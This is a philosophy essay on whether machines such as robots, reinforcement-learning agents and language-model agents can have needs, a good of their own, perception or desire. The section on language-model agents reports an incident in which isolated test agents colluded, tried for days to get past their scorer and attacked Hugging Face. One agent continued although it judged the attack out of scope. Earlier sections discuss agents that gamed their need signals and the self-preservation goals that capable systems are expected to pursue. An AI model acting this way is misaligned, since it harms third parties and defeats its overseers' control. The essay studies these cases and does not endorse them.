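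Robert Koons and Alexander Pruss, in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, reject Millikan's account for another reason. They argue that functionalists need a standard of normal working, which only powers of the kind Aristotle believed in can supply. In a thought experiment of Davidson's, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact double of a man. The double has no ancestors, so on Millikan's account its heart has no function, although it pumps blood well.

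Millikan accepts this result. She says her theory describes what functions are in the actual world, much as a chemist's theory describes what water is, and need not match what we would say about fantastic cases. This is a fair defence of her account as biology. But poison would presumably harm the double on its first day, which is hard to explain if its good depends on its history. Her account handles the synthetic bacterium more easily, since the chemists copied a design that natural selection had already shaped.

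### When a machine protects itself

The self-maintenance account is the most useful of the three for judging machines, because its test is what a system does for itself, not who made it. It supports the absence claim about the vacuum cleaner, which makes and repairs none of its own parts, but not the impossibility claim, because it does not rule out people building a system that makes and repairs its own parts.

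In *The Ontology of AI*, Crespo (2024) applies Aristotle's categories to AI as an artefact and asks whether it can think. He concludes that it can perform certain intellectual activities but cannot grasp essences and causes by abstracting them from particular things. He therefore calls it "nominalist", after the view that only particular things exist and general terms are just names. Even if Crespo is right, this limit does not show that AI lacks a good of its own, because dogs and oak trees have one without grasping essences.

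Fourie raises a more relevant problem, which is that an AI system has several layers. Hardware is the matter for computing infrastructure, which is the matter for a trained model, which is the matter for a service that people use. Different people can impose different ends on each layer, and these ends may conflict. Anyone who credits such a system with a good of its own has to say which layer the good belongs to. We don't have this difficulty with a dog, because the same animal digests and sees.

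Fourie's account also bears on machines that seem to look after themselves. AI safety researchers expect capable systems with very different goals to preserve themselves and acquire resources, because a system that is still running can achieve more. They call these aims *instrumental goals*. Fourie explains many of them by hypothetical necessity. If a vacuum cleaner is to finish the carpet, it must not fall down the stairs or run out of power. It avoids the stairs so that it can clean the carpet, which is its owner's concern. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals, for example by limiting how far ahead a system plans, and not expect to eliminate them. That advice could be sensible even if some machines did have a good of their own.

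An engineer could test whether a cleaning robot protects itself only for the sake of its task by giving it a task that would destroy it, such as driving into a flooded cellar to block a drain. If the robot drives straight in, it probably avoided stairs only so that it could keep cleaning. This would not prove that it has no good of its own, since a honeybee has one and will still sting an intruder, even though stinging can kill it. If the robot refuses, it may have something at stake, or it may just be avoiding water because it learned to in training. The engineer would have to find out whether staying dry does anything for the robot besides keeping it available for work.

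## What would have to be built to close the gap

Instead of testing existing robots for a good of their own, an engineer could try to build one that has it. If such a good comes from self-maintenance, the machine would have to meet four requirements:

- *Stakes*: at least one of its states, such as its store of energy or the condition of its joints, affects whether it goes on existing.
- *Sensing*: it detects that state.
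- *Control*: what it detects governs what it does.
- *Upkeep*: what it does sustains the body or organisation that does it.

A robot vacuum cleaner already has sensing and control, but its only upkeep is recharging, and it has hardly any stakes because a flat battery leaves it intact. A candle flame has stakes and upkeep but no sensing or control. A dog has all four. A machine with all four might still have no awareness, but things could go well or badly for it.

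### Reward as the relief of a need

In reinforcement learning, an engineer usually decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that an animal's reward depends on the state of its body. Each quantity the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, has a *set point*. The *drive* is the body's distance from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive. For a single quantity with level *H* and set point *H\**, and a meal that adds *K*, the simplest version is:

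*D*(*H*) = |*H\** − *H*|

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

Suppose the set point is 100 and the meal adds 30. A hungry animal at 60 is 40 short before the meal and 10 short after it, so the reward is 40 − 10 = 30. A nearly full animal at 95 is 5 short before the meal and 25 over after it, so the reward is 5 − 25 = −20, which makes the same meal punishing.

But at 40 the meal is again worth only 30, whereas rats work harder for food the longer they have gone without it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a more general drive,

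*D* = (Σ |*h\** − *h*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*), with *n* > *m* > 1,

where the sum covers all the quantities the body regulates. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of its distance from the set point, and hunger makes the meal more valuable:

| Level before the meal | Level after | Reward with simple distance | Reward with squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 3,600 − 900 = 2,700 |
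| 60 | 90 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 1,600 − 100 = 1,500 |
| 95 | 125 | 5 − 25 = −20 | 25 − 625 = −600 |

Later rewards also have to count for less. Otherwise, if reward is simply the reduction in distance from a set point of 100, an animal that starves from 60 to 20 and then eats its way up to 100 collects −40 and then +80. Its total is 40, the same as if it had gone straight from 60 to 100. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when later rewards count for less, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimises deviations from the set point, with earlier deviations counting for more.

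For some needs, a surplus shouldn't count as much as a shortage. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) notes that a sated agent would not try to return to the threshold of hunger, and considers a version that counts only shortages.

An animal also has to estimate what food or water will do for it before digesting it. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered it straight to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge by taste and other sensations in the mouth, and so assign no value to water they cannot taste. Saccharin, by contrast, tastes as if it will relieve a need but doesn't, so it is an apparent good in Aristotle's sense.

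The model senses and controls a level, but its set point is a number in a program. If the level falls to zero, nothing happens to the program unless a programmer has arranged for it.

### Agents with simulated needs

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a body as *vulnerable* if its needs affect its ability to meet them, so that it becomes less able to maintain itself as it deteriorates. In one of the paper's simulations, two agents move around a field and can collect food, eat it or pass it to each other. Each agent's energy has a set point of 0, falls by 0.001 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. Below −0.7 an agent can't move, so its partner has to feed it. If either agent falls below −1, the run ends. An agent that starts at 0 and never eats therefore loses the ability to move after about 700 steps, and the run ends after about 1,000.

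In a simpler simulation, one agent had all the food and could eat it or pass it to a partner that had no other source. When the agent's reward depended only on its own energy, it rarely passed any food, whether or not it could observe the partner's energy. It began to share only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own. Sensing a need is therefore not enough for that need to control behavior, because the agent that could observe its partner's hunger got no reward for relieving it.

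The program ended a run when either agent had been low on energy for ten steps in a row. The selfish agent cut its own run short by not feeding its partner, probably because its reward depended on its energy level, not on how long the run lasted.

An agent can also satisfy a need variable without doing the task the variable was meant to serve. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents earned rewards for finishing and for relieving their needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents without this action learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs, while agents with it learned the task in only 2 of 80. In a second task, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20.

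The agents could have earned more reward by finishing the task than by giving up on it. The three needs started at 0.5 each, and the drive was the sum of their squares, 0.75. An agent can't relieve more drive than it starts with, so relieving its needs could earn it at most 0.75 in total per episode. Metoyer calculated that some way of finishing the task earned more than this in every layout checked, and that the best routes with the reset available used it once or twice and still reached the goal. The agents failed to learn this. In a further test, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run.

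Metoyer's agents had sensors for their needs and rewards for relieving them, but no actual shortage that could harm them, so resetting the needs relieved nothing. A dog that could switch off its hunger might stop eating too, but it would then starve.

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to give a program real stakes. They criticize earlier systems for regulating arbitrary values that someone had labelled "homeostatic". Their network classifies handwritten digits, and the digits it accepts alter its *learning rate*, which sets how much it adjusts itself after each example. Digits from 5 to 9 raise the rate, and digits from 0 to 4 lower it. At regular intervals, the network predicts how the current digit would change its rate and estimates from recent examples whether the change would make it more accurate. It then accepts or rejects the digit.

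The researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of pairs of digits, so that a picture of a nine might count as a zero. At the highest rate of swapping, a network with a constant learning rate fell to near chance, while theirs kept improving. With no swapping, their network did slightly worse. They did not compare it with standard methods for adjusting the learning rate.

The network is less vulnerable than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, an accepted digit has the effect the network predicts even if the network has misclassified it, as if a person who mistook beer for coffee became more alert after drinking it. A learning rate of zero would also leave the network unchanged, so it could not learn but would not fall apart.

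### Robots that eat, and robots that take in parts

Researchers in Bristol built robots that get their energy from food. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes EcoBot-II, which could run on dead flies. Bacteria in its microbial fuel cells broke the flies down and produced electricity. It ran for 12 days in endurance tests. The bacteria came from sewage sludge and powered the robot's sensing, computing, communication and movement, according to *EcoBot-II* (Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues). But somebody had to feed the robot, and in *Artificial symbiosis* the team claimed only a "partial form of energetic autonomy".

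Its successor, EcoBot-III, collected its own food and water. Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) reports that it ran unaided for up to seven days and could move towards light, though it used only about 1% of the energy in its food. It also expelled its waste, which according to Scientific American would otherwise have poisoned the bacteria.

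EcoBot-III cannot keep running without food, which is a first step toward giving a robot something at stake. But collecting food doesn't prove that a need controls the collecting, because a robot that visited a feeder on a fixed timetable would get the same meals. An engineer could test for this by filling the robot up just before a meal and seeing whether it still goes to eat. The food also supplies only energy and never repairs a motor, and the only parts of the robot that grow and can starve are the bacteria. On the self-maintenance account, the bacteria have a good of their own, but the robot that carries and feeds them does not.

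In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) proposed a different kind of body, built from soft materials, for a machine with the goal of preserving itself. They point out that people who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals often don't say whose goals. Their references include work on an electronic skin that detects and locates damage and on electronics that heal themselves. The same material could give a machine both stakes and sensing, and some upkeep if it healed. They expected such machines to have equivalents of feeling, but the paper doesn't report a working robot.

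Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robots that can replace parts of themselves, described in *Robot Metabolism* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025. Their basic unit, the Truss Link, is a motorised bar that extends from 28 cm to 43 cm, with batteries inside and a magnetic connector at each end. Six links crawled together to form a triangle and a three-pointed star. These joined and folded into a tetrahedron, which then picked up a seventh link to use as a walking stick.

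On a 10-degree downward slope, the tetrahedron was over 66.5% faster with the stick than without it. It covered less ground per step but took a step every 16 seconds instead of every 36, and its speed varied a good deal. In another test, the robot dropped a stick that had lost power and replaced it with a link it had found.

An operator at a keyboard controlled the links in all the physical experiments. The team spent 37 attempts adjusting the track while the operator learned the controls, and the first tetrahedron formed on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, the shape that folds into a tetrahedron appeared 44.3% of the time, but the tetrahedron itself apparently never formed.

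The operator therefore supplies both the sensing and the purpose, as the pilot does in Jonas's torpedo. The only relevant rule the links follow on their own is to contract and let go when their power runs low. The researchers compare this to programmed cell death, because losing a link can save the robot.

The robot maintains itself more fully than EcoBot does, but it takes in ready-made parts and does not make its own motors, magnets or batteries. An animal grows its body parts from the food it eats.

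| Construction | Stakes | Sensing | Control | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and Man's agents | Only in the simulation | Yes, of simulated energy | Yes | Only in the simulation |
| Metoyer's agents | None | Yes, of three installed needs | Yes, but it often broke down when they could reset their needs | None |
| Man and colleagues' network | Its ability to learn, but not its existence | It tests its accuracy on recent examples | Yes, by a fixed rule | It keeps itself able to learn |
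| EcoBot-III | It stops without food and water | Collecting food does not show this | Collecting food does not show this | It feeds its bacteria but repairs nothing |
| Truss Link robot | It can lose power or come apart | Low power | Mostly by an operator | It replaces parts but makes none |

### Whether an installed need is a real need

Suppose an engineer combines these designs in a robot that digests flies, looks for more as its energy falls and replaces its worn joints. A critic can still object that the robot has only a model of hunger, because the engineer installed its need for energy. The usual reply is that animals didn't choose their needs either. Keramati and Gutkin, for example, treat set points as something evolution could have adjusted.

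This is a good reply if the critic is objecting to where the need came from, but the critic may mean that the need is only a number. A dog's hunger indicates a shortage that exists whether or not the dog feels hungry, while Metoyer's agents had an indicator but no shortage for it to indicate.

To test whether a robot has a real shortage or only a number that represents one, an engineer can fix its energy indicator at "full" and change nothing else. The fly-eating robot would stop looking for flies and later come to a halt, so it has a real shortage as well as the number.

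It is less clear that the shortage is bad *for the robot*. If another fly can restart it, perhaps the shortage has harmed only its work. The engineer could add a fuse that destroys the processor when the energy runs out. The robot would then depend on flies for its existence, but it would be strange if a fuse could give it a good of its own.

The fuse adds a threat to the robot but does nothing to make or maintain it. A dog needs food because its body constantly rebuilds itself from what it eats, and this rebuilding also keeps the dog alive. To give a machine this kind of need, an engineer would have to build one that continually remakes itself, and the need would follow from that. The critic could still say that the machine feels nothing, but could no longer dismiss its need as just a model of a need.

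### Whether a simulated body could be enough

On a functionalist theory of desire, an agent with a simulated body could want simulated food if its internal states played the right role. Whether it could also have a good of its own depends on what would be lost if it starved.

When the energy of one of Yoshida and Man's agents falls below −1, the program ends the run. The network that controlled the agent remains, and training can use the failure to improve it, so starvation that may be bad for the simulated agent could be useful to the network. In the field simulation, both agents shared the same network settings, so the network that controlled the agent that starved also controlled the other.

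The simulated figure does nothing to hold itself together. The simulation recalculates its position and energy at every step, as it would for a simulated rock. This is a difficulty for a defender who says that the good belongs to the figure.

A program could maintain itself in a more literal sense if it had to earn the computer time it used and repair errors in its own stored code. If it failed to do so, it would stop running and gradually become corrupted. It would need no simulated body, because its activity would really be keeping it going. Someone who thinks that only living matter can have needs would reject this example, but the self-maintenance account gives no obvious reason to reject it. So a simulated body may not be necessary for having a good of one's own, and it is not enough either.

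### The enactive case for and against building one

Froese and Ziemke (2009) argue in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that a body with sensors and motors is not enough for anything to be significant from a robot's own point of view. They also require *constitutive autonomy*, which means roughly that a system's own activity makes it the distinct thing it is, and adaptivity, which Di Paolo had added to the idea of self-production.

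Researchers try to build such systems mainly for scientific reasons. They can test an account of living things by trying to build something that fits it. If a machine maintained itself in every way the account requires but still behaved much less flexibly than an insect, that would be evidence that the account was incomplete.

But enactive thinking also suggests that engineers will struggle to build one. Rafiee and Sutton distinguish a system's ability to evaluate its own behaviour from the source of the standards it uses. An engineer can program a robot to compare its energy with a set point, but the set point is the engineer's standard. To get standards that arise from the machine, the engineer would have to create conditions in which a self-maintaining system could form, and would have less control over what it did. Froese and Ziemke accept that this is a serious challenge for existing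 methods. They also allow that the limits of present robots may not matter to engineers. A vacuum cleaner, for example, can clean a carpet without having a stake in its own survival.

A machine with such a stake might also be dangerous. Man and colleagues raise this worry about robots optimised for self-preservation, and consider giving them more feelings so that they can understand the interests of others. Yoshida and Man's results suggest that understanding would not be enough, since their agents shared food only when a partner's need counted as partly their own. The researchers had to build in that concern, which is awkward for anyone who wants all the machine's standards to arise from the machine.

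Success would also make it possible for people to harm the machine. If an engineer sent a robot with a good of its own into a flooded cellar to block a drain, water damage would harm the robot as well as cost its owner money.

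## A worked judgement: a language-model agent

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of software agents on a computer security test. Each had to break into a practice program by exploiting a specific flaw, and some worked for days. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, began leaving each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research nonprofit, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

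Each of these was a *language-model agent*, a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs have effects and it receives the results. They didn't move around physically, but they are a much harder case than the vacuum cleaner because they pursued something for a long time, changed course when blocked and produced text about why.

### What is being judged

"The agent" could mean at least four things. The *weights* are the numbers set by training, and they do nothing until someone runs them. A *running instance* is one run of those weights on one task, with its own transcript. The *character* is whoever the text seems to come from, such as a polite assistant. The *whole system* is the model together with its tools, other agents and people.

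The verdict depends on whether we are judging instances or weights. One agent, known to the others as PHASEONE10841, handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. This was one instance helping another, but if we are judging weights, and both ran on the same ones (about 95% of the agents used a single internal model), it was more like a person leaving herself a note. Similarly, when some agents ended their own runs to find something out for the others, those instances lost their chance of passing but the weights lost nothing.

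The best candidate for a self-mover in Aristotle's sense is one running instance of the model together with its transcript and tools. Self-movement belongs to a whole that takes things in and then moves, and the model's weights alone do neither. Without the transcript, the instance would have no record of what it had already tried.

### The neutral description

The model receives a text and calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When the text contains a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, which the model then continues.

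The agent stores its weights, which don't change during the run, its transcript, which does, and any files it has saved. Unlike a thermostat, it has no separate part that compares the result with a set value. The transcript contains the task description and the latest result, and both influence the next command.

It is less obvious what the agents were correcting. Many had tasks that could not be done in the permitted way. Within hours they had found the correct answers another way, but their transcripts contained the assumption that a scoring program would check their method and fail them. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get past the supposed check. Their target was a pass from the scoring program described in their transcripts.

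### Whether it perceives

The agents received nearly everything as text. So did the language model that Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), but its task was closer to the vacuum cleaner's. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a plan of a grid with one symbol for each square, and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

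The model chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model was not just good at certain layouts.

The researchers then trained a decoder to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity. It was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it did badly with walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this to show that many mistakes come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That may be so, but a wrong move also has a fair chance of being right on an inaccurate map by luck.

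As with the blind agents' floor plans, decoding a map from the model's activity does not show that the model uses the map to navigate. When the researchers altered that activity to represent the goal or the agent in a different position, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. Altering single layers where the decoder had found the map had no effect on its choices. The researchers describe the causal link between the map and the model's choices as an open challenge.

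Even a proven link would be evidence of cognition in a broad sense, not of perception by Burge's criterion, because the text of a grid gives the goal's position directly. Arghal and colleagues also found that language-model agents, including the most advanced ones, did poorly when they had access to only part of a grid, and often doubled back for no reason. A functionalist can still point out that a language-model agent distinguishes between tool results and acts accordingly.

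### Tests of goals and preferences

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how far models use the abilities they have towards a goal someone gives them. They calculate

goal-directedness = (*actual* − *random*) / (*possible* − *random*),

where *actual* is the model's average score on a task, *random* is what random choices would score, and *possible* is what the model would score if it made full use of its abilities. They estimate the last figure by testing each ability separately.

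In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly off. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, so a random pair averages 15 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

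The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

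These models are now old, and the agents of July 2026 seem to have been persistent enough. But even for newer models, a high score on this measure isn't clear evidence of strong desire. A thermostat would score 1, because it always makes full use of its one ability. A low score isn't clear evidence of weak desire either. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short, in which case a carelessly built tower could result from two competing targets.

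*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test for intention. If an agent does something to bring about an outcome, it should change what it does once the outcome is guaranteed. When asked about chewing aspirin during a heart attack, GPT-4 told the user to seek medical help. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 suggested taking the aspirin. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It stopped trying once the user said "banana", but not when the user said "apple".

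This test neatly separates what a system aims at from side effects, but a cistern passes it too. The valve stays shut if you fill the tank with a bucket, and opens as usual if you empty the bucket on the floor instead. So the test identifies targets, but whether a target is also an intention depends on what else is true of the system.

Preferences might seem closer to desire. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single set of scores could account for the choices. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on that work, identifies the scoring method as a Thurstonian model. In such a model each outcome has an average score *μ* and a spread *σ*, and the probability of choosing A over B is

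*P* = Φ[(*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²)],

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If A averages 1, B averages 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the system should choose A about 92% of the time. If B beats C by the same margin, it should choose A over C more than 99% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of more capable models fitted such scores better.

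That result counts against the idea that models pick answers at random, but it concerns stated preferences, and nothing happened to the models as a result of their choices. The evidence would be stronger if the same outcome still won after the question was reworded and the order of the options reversed. If it didn't, the scores would partly depend on the wording or the order. The evidence would also be stronger if what a model chooses in words matched what it does when it has tools.

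Arghal and colleagues' experiments include something like the second check. In some grids, a key opened a door that blocked the way, and the model always fetched it and reached the goal. In others there was no door, but the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Where two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in games. Nobody had asked for keys, so the prompt alone did not determine what the model pursued. But an association can draw a system towards something it has no use for, so picking up the keys is weak evidence that the model wanted them.

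A version of the spoiled-food test would be more informative, provided that the agent was not just reproducing what it had read about rats.

### Motives in the METR report

Wijk and colleagues went further than these experiments by ascribing motives to agents. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tag the reason or reasons each one gave.

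| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol assigned each agent one main motive. For about 60 agents, the motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records.

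The ascription rests on another model's classification of text that the agents produced. The investigators had no time to check the tags in detail. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and some of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), one investigator half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The figures therefore show roughly what the transcripts contain, but are less certain evidence of what drove the agents.

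Targets alone can explain most of the table. An agent whose target is a passing score, and whose transcript describes a suspicious scorer, will look for information about the scorer. The false assumption is different, because we can't explain days of work on a check that didn't exist without mentioning how the agents represented the scorer. That is a reason to credit them with something like belief, but it leaves open whether they wanted to pass in any fuller sense than having a passing score as their target.

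The agents' help for their peers looks more like real concern. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, and one wrote "Sacrifice rational" before agreeing. David Rein, a METR staff member who did not work on the report, is quoted in Mother Jones calling the agents a "complex mini-society of AIs".

The agents may have volunteered for more mundane reasons. One researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Several of the volunteers had also concluded that the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. Another agent, which thought it still had a good chance of passing, dropped a risky experiment minutes before finishing because the danger to its own result outweighed the benefit. A controlled test could vary these factors one at a time, for example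 by making the same request to agents that expect to pass and agents that expect to fail.

METR has called for investigations into the causes of such behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behaviour. The answer would also matter to anyone who holds the reward-based theory of desire.

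### What the agents' words can show

One agent produced "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board. A person who wrote that would probably be excited. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how a model's text could be meaningful without any such state causing it. Even new sentences may inherit their meaning from the human writing used to train the model. The exclamation could therefore have its usual meaning even if the agent felt no excitement.

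Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If this is right, the agents never literally stated any reasons, and the investigators were classifying text that only looked like reasons.

But the text also affects what the agent does, whatever it means. Each command depends on the words before it, so an experimenter can delete or replace a stated reason and see whether the agent still issues the same command. If the command changes, the stated reason helped to produce it, and if not, the reason may only be a comment on a command the agent would have issued anyway.

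### Whether it acts, and whether anything is at stake for it

The agents come closer than any robot discussed so far to what Aristotle calls choice. They worked back from a goal to steps they could take immediately, divided the work and made promises. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail, tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently ran it after another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

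Unlike a dog, such an agent can also answer Anscombe's question "Why?" with something that has the form of a reason. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. This looks rather like weakness of will, but it also looks like the excuses people often write down, which a language model could easily have learned. To tell the two apart, we would again have to alter the agent's written reasoning and see whether its commands change.

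Butlin's test of learned instrumental behaviour is easier to pass. A language-model agent passes if it has had reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks as well as training to predict the next word of existing text. The next-word training alone is not enough, for the same reason that AlexNet's training was not.

To have a good of its own, an agent would need stakes, sensing, control and upkeep. The agents did track their remaining budget and adjust what they did accordingly, and some saved their notes so that the notes would survive a system reset. But both efforts served the task. Some of these agents faced a choice like the cleaning robot's at the flooded cellar. One agreed when asked to run an experiment that only an agent willing to accept "permadeath" should attempt. KAM1196A was more reluctant, and its reasoning included the phrase "gut says don't throw away", referring to its remaining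 budget. But it measured the potential loss by its chance of passing, and nothing indicates that a longer run would have benefited it in any other way.

### Three positions on language models

*Interpretationism* is closely related to Dennett's view. Lederman and Mahowald define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that all viable theories of this kind, and all viable theories that define desire by a disposition to act, imply that language agents have beliefs and desires. It adds that many of these theories imply the same about simpler systems.

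The July incident fits this position well. In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) points out that people ask questions because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know the answer. The same kind of explanation easily fits PHASEONE10841, which concluded that its task was impossible and then posted a message asking other agents for ideas. Bennett's unity condition, which was a problem for the vacuum cleaner, is also not much of a problem here. Hundreds of agents wrote programs, sent messages and ran experiments in response to very different information, and a single explanation, that they believed the scorer would check and wanted to get past it, covers most of what they did.

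*Pure* interpretationism, however, may also imply that a thermometer has beliefs and desires. To avoid this, *AI Wellbeing* describes a *supplemented* version with background conditions. Whether a language-model agent qualifies then depends largely on what those conditions are. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act, which such an agent might well have. If the conditions included having a good of one's own, the agent would be in the same position as the vacuum cleaner. Lederman and Mahowald say they make no claims about consciousness, so a follower of Aristotle can accept their sense of "desire" and still ask for more.

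Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that present AI has even basic agency. They think a bacterium has it because it adjusts to its surroundings in order to survive, which doesn't require consciousness, whereas AI systems work towards objectives that people have specified. Barandiaran and his colleagues hold a similar position, since their conditions for agency include norms that arise from the system's own activity. A running instance fails that condition because the evaluators set the standard for a "pass".

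Part of Formosa and colleagues' case has become less convincing. They describe language models as static and purely reactive, but the July agents devised methods that nobody had given them and revised those methods as results came in, even though the agents' weights stayed fixed. Formosa and colleagues also compare AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. Such people may lack autonomy, but they still have desires and act on them, so the comparison is a better argument against full autonomy than against basic agency. Their point about survival still holds, because nothing these agents did kept them going for their own sake.

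On a third view, the model plays a character. We can truly say that Hamlet wants revenge and hesitates to take it without believing that anyone on stage does either. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) takes a similar approach to chatbots. Applied to the July agents, this view would mean that KAM1196A's reluctance belonged to a character in a text.

This explains the exclamations and the talk of sacrifice rather well, but it explains the attack less well, because the agents' commands ran on real computers, whereas Hamlet's sword doesn't hurt anyone in the audience. If a model reliably does whatever its character would do, it has a real target, even if the character's feelings are fictional. Some tendencies also seem to depend on more than the role. Everitt and colleagues found that the ranking of models by goal-directedness stayed roughly the same across tasks, and that encouragement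 had only a limited effect on the scores. An aim that persisted after someone gave the model a new role would be better evidence about the model than one that disappeared, which would belong to the character.

### A robot that follows instructions

Engineers now also build robots around a single network that takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and moves the arm and wheels. They often train it on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. Suppose such a robot can find and move a cup in a kitchen it has never been in.

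The thing being judged is a little clearer here, because there is one body. For the neutral description, the most useful test is to change the instruction. If the robot puts the cup on the shelf when someone asks for the shelf, the instruction sets its target. If it still heads for the sink, it may have learned only that cups go in sinks, as the agent in the coin game learned to run to the end of the level.

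The robot is a better candidate for perception than the language-model agent. The robot has to open its gripper to the right width to grasp a cup, so an experimenter can repeat the two-chair test with a small cup nearby and a large one further away. If the gripper opens correctly for both, the robot meets Burge's criterion, at least for cups.

The claim that the robot has desires is harder to support. The people in the recordings wanted the cup in the sink, and the robot learned to move as they did. It has no reward of its own to represent and gives no account of why the sink is a good place for a cup. If someone moves the cup while the robot is reaching for it, the robot can follow, so it passes Frankfurt's test of guidance if it is an agent at all. But a robot trained only on recordings has not learned from the effects of its own movements, so it fails Butlin's test until its makers add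 reinforcement learning. Success in unfamiliar kitchens would show that the robot's abilities carry over, but it would not be evidence that the robot wants the cup in the sink, and it would not change the result of either test.

### The verdicts

In this table, "supported" means the evidence favours a yes. "Unsupported" means there is no good reason so far to say yes, though the answer may still be yes. "Undecided" means the evidence can be read either way or the decisive test has not been done. The last column is for a robot like the one just described, trained only on recordings.

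| Step | Theory or criterion | Language-model agent | Instruction-following robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Functionalist: its states distinguish things and guide what it does | Supported | Supported |
| Perception | Burge: it tracks a constant property through changing stimulation | Unsupported for text | Undecided until someone tries the two cups |
| Perception | Something appears to it | Unsupported | Unsupported |
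| Desire | Disposition to bring something about | Supported | Supported |
| Desire | Pure interpretationism | Supported | Supported |
| Desire | Reward-based learning | Undecided | Unsupported |
| Desire | Seeing something as good | Undecided, because its words may not be judgements | Unsupported |
| Desire | Felt pleasure and pain | Unsupported | Unsupported |
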